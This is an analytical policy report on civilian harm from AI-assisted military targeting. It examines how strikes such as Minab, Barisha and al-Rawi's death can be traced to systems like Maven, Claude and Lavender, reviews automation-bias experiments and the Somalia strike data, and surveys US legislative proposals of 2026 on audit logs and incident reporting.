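Legal duties were slow to change American practice but hard to remove. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center, but the law was still in force a year later, so the Center survived with a handful of staff. Colby's reply shows that the Pentagon may need only one designated official and a few full-time employees to claim compliance with a broadly worded duty. Officials have less discretion when the law lists the facts they must publish. The Pentagon's casualty report for 2025 was late and had gaps, but anyone can compare it with Section 1057 and see which items are missing.

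Journalists got faster results. In both Washington and The Hague, officials already had most of the facts, and exposure made it politically damaging to do nothing. Exposure works only on ministers who are bothered by embarrassment. News coverage of the Minab strike did not lead the Pentagon to rebuild Central Command's team. Bryant nevertheless believes that press coverage and pressure from Democrats in Congress kept the Center open, because Hegseth needed to be able to say that the programme still existed.

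The evidence that reporting changed how troops fight is strongest for internal tracking. ISAF's data on civilian casualties led to specific rules, and the casualty rate fell while analysts were collecting the data. But tracking needs a commander who wants the results, and McChrystal wanted them because he thought killing civilians would lose him the war. A military that expects to win from the air in a few weeks has less reason to track civilian casualties.

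Public totals have the weakest record of causing change. They let outsiders challenge ISAF's numbers, but the toll in Afghanistan rose after 2017 even though the totals recorded the increase. They are also too coarse to show what needs fixing. Nils Weidmann, a political scientist who studies insurgencies, asked in Science what anyone could do with "national yearly numbers". ISAF's analysts could identify the danger from convoys and checkpoints because they had recorded how each person was killed or injured, which an annual total does not show.

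## Tracing a particular strike to an AI system

A military can learn from AI-assisted strikes, as ISAF learned from convoy accidents, only if it knows which strikes AI contributed to and what it contributed. The public evidence comes mainly from three US strikes, in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and from what Israeli officers have told journalists about the Lavender system in Gaza. No government appears to have publicly accepted that AI led to a civilian's death in any of these cases.

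### Three meanings of "AI was used"

People who say that AI was used in a strike may mean any of three things:

- The system was available. Staff used it in the campaign, though not necessarily for this target.
- Its output was in the target file, the material on which the commander based the decision. The output could be a detection in a video, a summary of intelligence reports or a place on a ranked list.
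- Its output changed the decision. Without it, the commander would have struck something else, waited or not attacked at all.

A contract or an official's general remark can show that a system was available, but investigators need a strike's targeting file to show that it contained the system's output. It is much harder to prove that the output changed the decision, because that depends on what people would have done without it. A changed decision does not imply a software error, since a strike based on a correct detection can still kill civilians. An incorrect detection can also have no effect if nobody reads the file.

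It is easy to mistake Maven's availability during a strike for evidence that it helped choose the target. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, explains that computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. A user can select one, compare the aircraft within reach, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. But a user could also open a target that analysts had listed years earlier and use Maven only to choose an aircraft. The total of more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war may include both targets that Maven detected and targets that analysts had already listed.

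### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. A strike that night hit a parked car in western Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. His family needed two days to gather his remains.

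The Pentagon accepted the death in the Al Qaim entry of its report on 2024 but did not name him. In their joint investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars and The Independent identified him and asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

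Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose the target. An assessment that does not mention AI is therefore weak evidence that AI was not used.

The second answer is more surprising because the command had matched the death to a strike and investigated it, so it knew the time and place. It apparently lacked a link between that strike and a list of the targets Maven had helped to find. Alternatively, no such list may have existed, and Moore may have been speaking generally. The case shows that Maven was available to the people planning that night's strikes, but it doesn't show that the file on the car included Maven's output.

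### The vehicle at Barisha

Manson's book credits Maven with detecting the vehicle that US forces attacked during the 2019 raid on al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Shabibi reports that most American surveillance was trained on his compound, about 300 metres away, and that human observers had missed the vehicle. If this account is right, AI probably changed the decision, because US forces could not have attacked a vehicle they hadn't noticed, although someone might have spotted it a minute later.

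The software apparently identified the vehicle correctly. One or more people then decided that it was a threat, for reasons the military has not made public. The Pentagon rejected the survivor's claim that he and his two dead friends were farm workers. It then opened a second review, prompted by an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the result.

AI's influence on a decision is clearer in the Barisha case than in the al-Rawi case, although the evidence comes from one book. But an official count of civilians killed in AI-assisted strikes would presumably leave out the two people killed at Barisha, because the Pentagon has not accepted that they were civilians.

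### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. On 11 March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. In April, the prosecutor of Minab county lowered the toll from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month foetus. Investigators could identify many of the bodies only through DNA tests, which may explain why the early totals were too high.

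Airwars (2026) now counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission reached the same two numbers. The mission may have used some of the same sources as Airwars. In July, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* still cited an Iranian state media figure of 168 children and 14 adults. The 168 is probably an early count of all the dead, misreported as the number of children.

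There is also little doubt that a US weapon hit the school. Cohen reports that within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. According to Airwars, by June the government had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

The explanations for the strike come mostly from anonymous officials. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the error was human. Former officers told Albergotti that the compound was probably on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. The school had been inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's satellite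 analysis, cited by Livingstone. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error.

Later reports revealed some of what investigators had found. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019 in a system not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times but nobody updated the database, according to press reports cited in a July letter from senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The Pentagon's target-development platform also contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that senior officials ignored these alerts for "expediency".

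In September, American media added over-reliance on AI to the investigators' list of causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of the American reports by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day, and that some staff trusted these recommendations too much. Civilian harm specialists had not assessed the site beforehand.

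These accounts are largely compatible. People made the original error and left it in the database. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven then turned the faulty record into a recommendation, and staff who believed the software would catch old data had less reason to check it. The target file therefore probably included AI output.

It is less clear that the output changed the decision. A planner working from the old list could have chosen the same site. But at the pace of targeting before Maven, US forces might have struck the school days later or not at all. An investigator who looked only for a faulty recommendation would miss this effect. Lawfare also describes bad data as the likely cause, and warns that AI lets a military act on it with unprecedented speed and scale.

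The part that language models played is even harder to establish. Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven, and press accounts of its work differ:

- The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.
- Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for "target identification", among other tasks.
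- The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according to The Next Web. This is plausible because the model ran on classified networks. Anthropic may therefore be unable to provide the information the Pentagon has withheld.

Investigators submitted a report to Central Command in April. Cohen's sources said the command let only a handful of officers see the details, although the interviews might have helped commanders still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told Cohen the investigation was meant to replace that stage.

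More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publishing the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to EconoTimes. The Pentagon had still not released them as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

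### Lavender in Gaza

Journalists have detailed testimony about how Israeli officers used Lavender, but they cannot connect that testimony to particular deaths. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. At one stage, Lavender had identified 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. One officer, quoted by Airwars, said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about five working weeks.

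The officers told +972 Magazine that the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people Lavender marked, it wrongly marked about 3,700, though the sample may not have resembled the later list. This figure is not an estimate of civilian deaths, because the army has not published how many of the 37,000 it attacked. The figure also leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people Lavender had identified correctly.

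The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies fighters or predicts whether someone is one. It told The Guardian that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Part of this dispute is about what officers did with the output. The rules could require an independent examination, and officers could still skip it in practice. Consistent testimony from several officers is fairly good evidence of how their units worked, but a bereaved family could not use it to show that Lavender had marked their relative. The family would need the record for that person. To test the claim about 20-second reviews, an investigator would need to know what the officer opened and for how long.

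### The label on machine-generated intelligence

The US government already labels some intelligence that AI produces. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite and aerial imagery, and in 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced that it puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around such AI products. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label includes a matrix that shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only disseminated the product. Software generates these details automatically. The agency would not release a picture of the label or its full text.

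The agency describes the label as covering how a product was made. Nothing in that description suggests that it also records who used the image to plan a strike, what other evidence they had or what they decided. Only one agency's products carry the label, so it would presumably not appear on a summary that Claude or Grok wrote inside Maven. If a planner copied coordinates from a labelled image into a target file, the label might not be copied with them. At Minab, the label would not have warned of the main problem, because people had created the faulty record.

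Still, the label weakens the argument that militaries cannot track AI's contributions. Software that can mark an image automatically could presumably also copy that mark into the target file and the civilian harm assessment. Central Command could then have answered part of Airwars' question from its records.

### What an audit log would have to hold

An audit log could settle much more than a label. The four cases suggest what it would need to contain:

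| Question for investigators | Entry needed in the log | Case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which strike do these entries belong to? | One identifier shared by the target file, the weapon release and the civilian harm assessment | Al-Rawi |
| Which software produced the output? | Name and version of each model, and what the user asked it to do | Minab |
| What information did it use? | The target record and images as they stood at the time, with their dates | Minab |
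| What did the user see? | The output, any confidence score or rank, and any warnings | Barisha, Minab |
| Who identified the target first? | Times of the AI output and of any human nomination | Barisha, Minab |
| What did the user do? | Sources opened, time spent, warnings dismissed, and the decision | Lavender, Minab |

Much of this information already passes through Maven. In a March presentation that CSIS quotes, the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Having the work in one program should make a decision easier to reconstruct if the software stores each step. But Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, so investigators would need to know which ones contributed to a target. They would also need records from outside Maven. The 2019 note about the Minab school was in a separate tool, and a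 log of Maven alone might not have shown that it existed.

The log should include recommendations that people rejected. If an officer approved 50 targets in a row, investigators would need to know whether he rejected any others that day to distinguish a careful reviewer who received good recommendations from one who approved everything. The military would also have to keep the log for years, since it acknowledged some deaths from 2018 only in its report on 2025.

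Even with a complete log, investigators cannot tell from the log alone what a commander would have done without the software, but the order of events helps. If an analyst nominated the target before the software did, AI was less likely to have been decisive. Viewing times are more ambiguous, because an officer who looked at a screen for 20 seconds may have studied the same target on paper the day before. Investigators would still have to interview people. A unit could learn more by having some reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the recommendation, but this would take up some of the time that commanders hope to save by using the software.

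Several bills before Congress in 2026 would require some kind of record-keeping. Senator Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon retain records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI. Just Security finds that the bills give little guidance on what information the Pentagon must keep so that a decision can be reconstructed. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would also create a repository of military AI failures, but it might not cover a case like Minab, because software that repeats a wrong database entry may not count as having failed. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the Iran war had largely performed as programmed.

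## Measuring whether AI changes the risk to civilians

With complete audit logs, investigators could compare how often strikes harmed civilians with and without AI's involvement. No military appears to have published such a comparison. Researchers have instead tested the software's accuracy, run experiments on people who receive AI advice, and compared one air campaign before and after Maven was introduced.

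### Accuracy tests of Maven

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are old. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that it correctly identified tanks about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and was less accurate in snow. Reported accuracy in the first deployments, in December 2017, varies even more. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson's book puts the first models' accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 per cent. Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), says that more than half of Maven's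 early detections were wrong.

Terrain and weather explain some of this variation, and different definitions of accuracy probably explain some of the rest. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. A model flags 18 of the military vehicles and 49 of the 980 civilian ones. It has classified about 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly and found 90 per cent of the military ones, but 73 per cent of its flags are wrong. A supplier could truthfully advertise either of the first two figures, though the third would matter most to an operator who has to check the flags.

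Since those early tests, Maven's developers have trained models on satellite images and added language models, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy test. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast recorded during the Iran war, Bateman and Manson (2026) still treat AI's battlefield performance as an open question.

Even a good recent test would not measure the risk to civilians. If an analyst checks the 49 false flags and rejects them all, nobody is harmed. A correct flag can still lead to civilian deaths, because the strike may kill people near the vehicle, or because the vehicle fits the label but its occupants are not fighters. The model's misses also affect the risk. People near a tank may be spared if the model misses it, but if the model misses a child beside the tank, the child may be killed. A score for tanks does not measure how well the model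 finds children.

Nor would better recognition have corrected the misreading of the Razzo family's house in Mosul or the outdated record of the school in Minab.

### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

Militaries rely on people to catch the software's errors, so researchers have tested how readily people accept bad advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments framed as drone warfare. Participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or ally symbol, for 650 milliseconds each. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong,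 but participants did not know that its advice was random. It disagreed with them in half of the 12 rounds.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct before the advice | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

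When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answers. The advice therefore lowered their accuracy over the whole task by roughly 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, about half the losses in the table.

The design encouraged participants to defer to the robot, because the symbol had vanished and they had nothing to check the robot's opinion against. Their average confidence in their first answers was also only about 55 per cent. The experiments included no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague. Participants were less willing to change an answer of "ally" than one of "enemy", a form of caution that would protect civilians. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

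*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested advice from both an AI and a human analyst. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. The AI or the analyst then made a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of cases. With AI advice, the estimated rate of changing answers was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who know a little about AI may therefore defer to it more than people who know nothing about it. But these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice rather than error.

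*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best evidence on future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point did the same task. The paper compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

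Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate the danger of bad advice. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' modelled estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The real gap may be wider, because cadets did better in the practice rounds (77 per cent correct, against 52 per cent for the public), so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often.

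The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, about the same rate as the public. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of distrust because it seems to include many trials in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and the 516 trials analysed are about as many as 236 cadets would have produced in all their easier rounds with AI advice.

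Civilians can die when operators reject good advice from a system. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after dismissing their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

Cadets changed their answers much less often than Holbrook's participants did, probably in large part because they could check the advice, though the samples and tasks also differed. If so, an officer who can examine the source images is much better placed to judge the software's advice than one who sees only a name and a score. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. Giving such an adviser more weight is sensible if the description is true, but a military that does not know its software's error rate cannot tell its officers how far to trust it.

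West Point's training may not explain the difference between the cadets' answers and the public's. Only 45 per cent of the cadets invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT became widely known. None of the cadets was choosing real targets or working through a long shift.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted the AI. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following it blindly, but that is weak evidence against automation bias, because people who defer to a machine may not notice they do.

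### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by its special forces. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike and the changes follow:

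| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths.

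The rise in risk per strike, from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 32 of 153 (slightly over one in five), could be due to chance. If these were random samples of strikes, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Looser rules for strikes are another likely cause. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, according to The Intercept (2020). This lifted the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The stricter rule therefore applied for about 15 of the 24 months in the "before" period and none of the "after" period. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised the risk to civilians without any software.

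Strikes were also already increasing before Maven. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as the year before. Almost all of that year preceded Maven. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), officials attribute the continuing rise in Somalia to more capable local forces, who captured information in raids and used it to develop more targets.

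The number of US strikes is uncertain. Africa Command counted 47 in 2018 and Common Dreams gives 63 for 2019, a total of 110, while Airwars lists 153 alleged strikes in its two-year period. Over a longer period, *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) drew 329 likely US strikes from Airwars' records, of which Africa Command had claimed 245. Some of the rest may have been covert US strikes, and others may have been carried out by another country. Leaving them out would lower the counts of both deaths and strikes, so the rate could rise or fall.

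The biggest unknown is the share of strikes that Maven assisted. Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, but later found that it could sometimes help to detect people and vehicles. Maven may therefore have contributed to almost no strikes for part of the "after" period. If it had assisted only a quarter of all strikes and doubled the risk of harm in those, the overall rate would have risen from one in seven (about 14 per cent) to about 18 per cent, which this sample could not distinguish from no change.

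So the comparison cannot show that Maven led to more civilian deaths, and it cannot rule out that Maven made individual strikes safer while looser rules made them more dangerous. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, and the figures support that. A fairer test would compare strikes in the nine months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with strikes in the months after it arrived. But Africa Command counted only 35 strikes in all of 2017, so the earlier period would include very few.

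Official casualty figures would not help. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, but US forces have confirmed only five, which is too few to compare periods. For newer strikes, unlike in most campaigns, the number of strikes is public but the harm is not. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November, but had stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

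### The pace of the Iran war

AI can change the number of civilians killed without changing the risk in any one strike, because it lets a military strike more often. In 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day, according to Kraus. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kahn and colleagues cite a comparison in which 20 people in the corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. In the Iran war, they write, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

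Maven reportedly let US forces select ten times as many targets on the first day of that war. If that led to ten times as many strikes, the risk per strike would have to fall by 90 per cent for civilian harm to stay the same. If AI halved the risk per strike, harm would still be five times as high. This arithmetic may not hold over a whole war. A military with a fixed list of targets might finish it sooner, and a shorter war could spare civilians, but commanders who can select targets faster might also lengthen the list.

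The public figures on Iran cannot show whether AI changes the risk to civilians. By mid-May 2026, Central Command had used 13,629 munitions and had one open casualty investigation, while Airwars' count works out to about one incident of civilian harm per 45 munitions. Neither figure is a rate of harm per strike, because several munitions may hit one target, Israel was bombing Iran at the same time, and some incidents presumably went unreported.

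Even a perfect count of civilian harm in Iran would lack a comparison group. Maven was in general use, so planners may have prepared few US strikes without it. An earlier war would be a poor comparison because the targets, weapons and rules were different.

### The case that AI can protect civilians

Supporters of military AI argue that it can notice people whom tired or hurried analysts overlook. In 2023 CNA, a US research organisation, published the most detailed version of this argument. Its researchers analysed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm from 20 years of military operations, sorted the causes into 12 pathways, and concluded that AI could at least partly address every one. They proposed several uses to begin with:

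- alerting operators when people enter the area around a target
- comparing the images behind a collateral damage estimate with images taken just before the strike
- warning that the vehicle on screen is not the one the crew was following earlier
- recognising protected symbols such as the red cross

These uses address errors that investigators have found repeatedly, especially the failure to notice civilians near a target. An alert about someone walking towards a target could plausibly save lives if the crew could still divert or abort the weapon. It would help less with families indoors, although comparing images might reveal extra cars outside. CNA notes that modern sensors often use infrared, which makes coloured symbols harder to see, so a model for detecting red crosses would need colour images.

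CNA has good evidence about how civilians die but no trial showing that the software would have prevented the deaths. Every alert also takes an operator's attention, and operators may disconnect a system that gives too many false warnings, as operators in Somalia did with an early version of Maven. A military could test the idea fairly cheaply by running the software on archived video of past strikes, including ones that harmed nobody, and counting the civilians it found and the false alarms.

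Official and commercial statements claim more than this evidence supports. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, because people can validate its models' labels. But this protects civilians only if people actually validate the labels, and the experiments suggest that whether they do depends on what they can check.

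Members of the Maven team have pointed to particular mistakes that AI might have prevented. In 2021, a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One team member argued that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Kraus also describes a raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. The raid is evidence that the software can detect people whom analysts miss. The Kabul claim is much more speculative, because detecting people near a car does not establish whether the driver is a threat.

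A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". CNA has made specific proposals, but they involve software that looks for civilians. Evidence that such software works would not show that software for finding more targets is safe.

### How many strikes a comparison needs

Suppose that 5 per cent of strikes without AI harm civilians and 10 per cent of AI-assisted strikes do. This is a large difference, but an analyst would need many strikes to detect it reliably. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level) and want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). With two equal groups, the number of strikes needed in each is:

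n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²

Here a is 0.05, b is 0.10 and p is their average, 0.075. The two terms in the square brackets come to 0.730 and 0.312. Squaring their sum gives about 1.086, and dividing that by 0.0025 gives about 435 strikes in each group. Those 870 strikes would include about 65 that harmed civilians, 22 in one group and 43 or 44 in the other.

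The calculation assumes that the analyst learns of every harmful strike and knows which strikes AI assisted. If either assumption fails, the same formula gives a much larger number:

| What the analyst can see | Apparent rates of harm | Strikes needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Every harmful strike, correctly grouped | 5% and 10% | 435 |
| Half of the harmful strikes in both groups | 2.5% and 5% | 906 |
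| A tenth of the harmful strikes in both groups | 0.5% and 1% | about 4,700 |
| Every harmful strike, but a fifth of each group belongs in the other | 6% and 9% | about 1,200 |
| All harmful strikes without AI, but half of those with it | 5% and 5% | no number is enough |

The last row is the most troubling, because a larger sample would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. This could easily happen if a military uses AI most heavily in a fast campaign, where its few assessors may miss more of the harm than they would in a slow campaign without AI. The bias could also run the other way if AI-assisted strikes leave better records.

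Another problem arises if a government lists only the strikes that harmed civilians, because readers can't compare the risks without knowing the total number of strikes with and without AI. For example, a list of 44 AI-assisted strikes and 22 others could mean that AI doubled the risk, or that the military used AI in two-thirds of all its strikes and the risk was the same.

Few campaigns are large enough for the comparison. Airwars recorded 217 alleged strikes in Somalia over the four years that Shabibi studied, a quarter of the 870 needed. Distinguishing a rate of about 14 per cent from one of 21 per cent, roughly the change in Somalia, would take about 500 strikes in each group. Even at the record pace of 2026, Africa Command would need about four years to carry out 435 strikes, enough for one group. The Iran war involved well over 435 strikes, but it had no comparable group of strikes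 planned without AI.

Planners also do not choose at random when to use AI. If they used Maven mainly to target vehicles and relied on older target lists for buildings, AI-assisted strikes might look safer only because strikes on buildings tend to kill more people. An analyst would have to compare strikes on similar targets under similar rules, and each added criterion would leave fewer strikes to compare.

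## What a public report on AI-assisted targeting could contain

Congress could require the Pentagon to publish the number of AI-assisted strikes and how many of them harmed civilians. None of the main proposals of 2026 appears to require this. Under most of them, the Pentagon or legislators would receive reports of faulty software, and only one proposal lists civilian casualties among the incidents officials would have to report.

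### The American proposals

The annual defence bill is the most likely route into law. The House version has two relevant provisions, both from Representative Sara Jacobs. Section 1502 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons to cover AI that supports or recommends uses of force. In the Senate version, section 1647 would create a repository of AI failures. That section draws on the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to Just Security.

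Other members have proposed separate bills or amendments:

- Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*
- Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*
- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*
- Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*
- Representative Yassamin Ansari's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), on AI in the Iran strikes
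- H.R. 10189, a stand-alone bill on AI incident reporting

| Proposal | What triggers a report | Is civilian harm a trigger? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| House section 1502 and H.R. 10189 | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Not in the sponsors' description | The Pentagon |
| House section 1524 | Nothing (it changes policy) | No | Nobody |
| Senate section 1647 | Failures of autonomous weapons and military AI | Apparently not | A Pentagon repository |
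| Schiff | Critical incidents, reported every six months | Yes | Intelligence, armed services and judiciary committees of both houses |
| Kelly | Malfunctions, unintended behaviour, wrongly selected targets, failures of operator control | No | A Pentagon repository, with classified briefings to the defence committees every six months |
| Gillibrand | Security breaches and worrying model behaviour | No | The Pentagon, then the armed services committees within seven days |
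| Beyer | One report, a year after enactment | No | Armed services committees |
| Ansari | One report, 60 days after enactment | No | Congress |

None of the separate bills would require the Pentagon to publish anything about an incident, and Just Security describes no such requirement in either version of the defence bill. Ansari's amendment would require an unclassified report, with an optional classified annex, but would not require anyone to release the report. Two of the separate bills would require other material to be published. Schiff's would keep the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI public, and Kelly's would put the standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons on a public website.

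None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Democrats overwhelmingly opposed it because of the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version, S. 4784 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*), for the same reason. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still described the Senate bill as having passed only in committee. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed no compromise text in December, which is weak evidence that negotiators had not finished one.

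The House also voted to attach its defence bill to a voter identification bill that the Senate's Republican leaders say they lack the votes to pass. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

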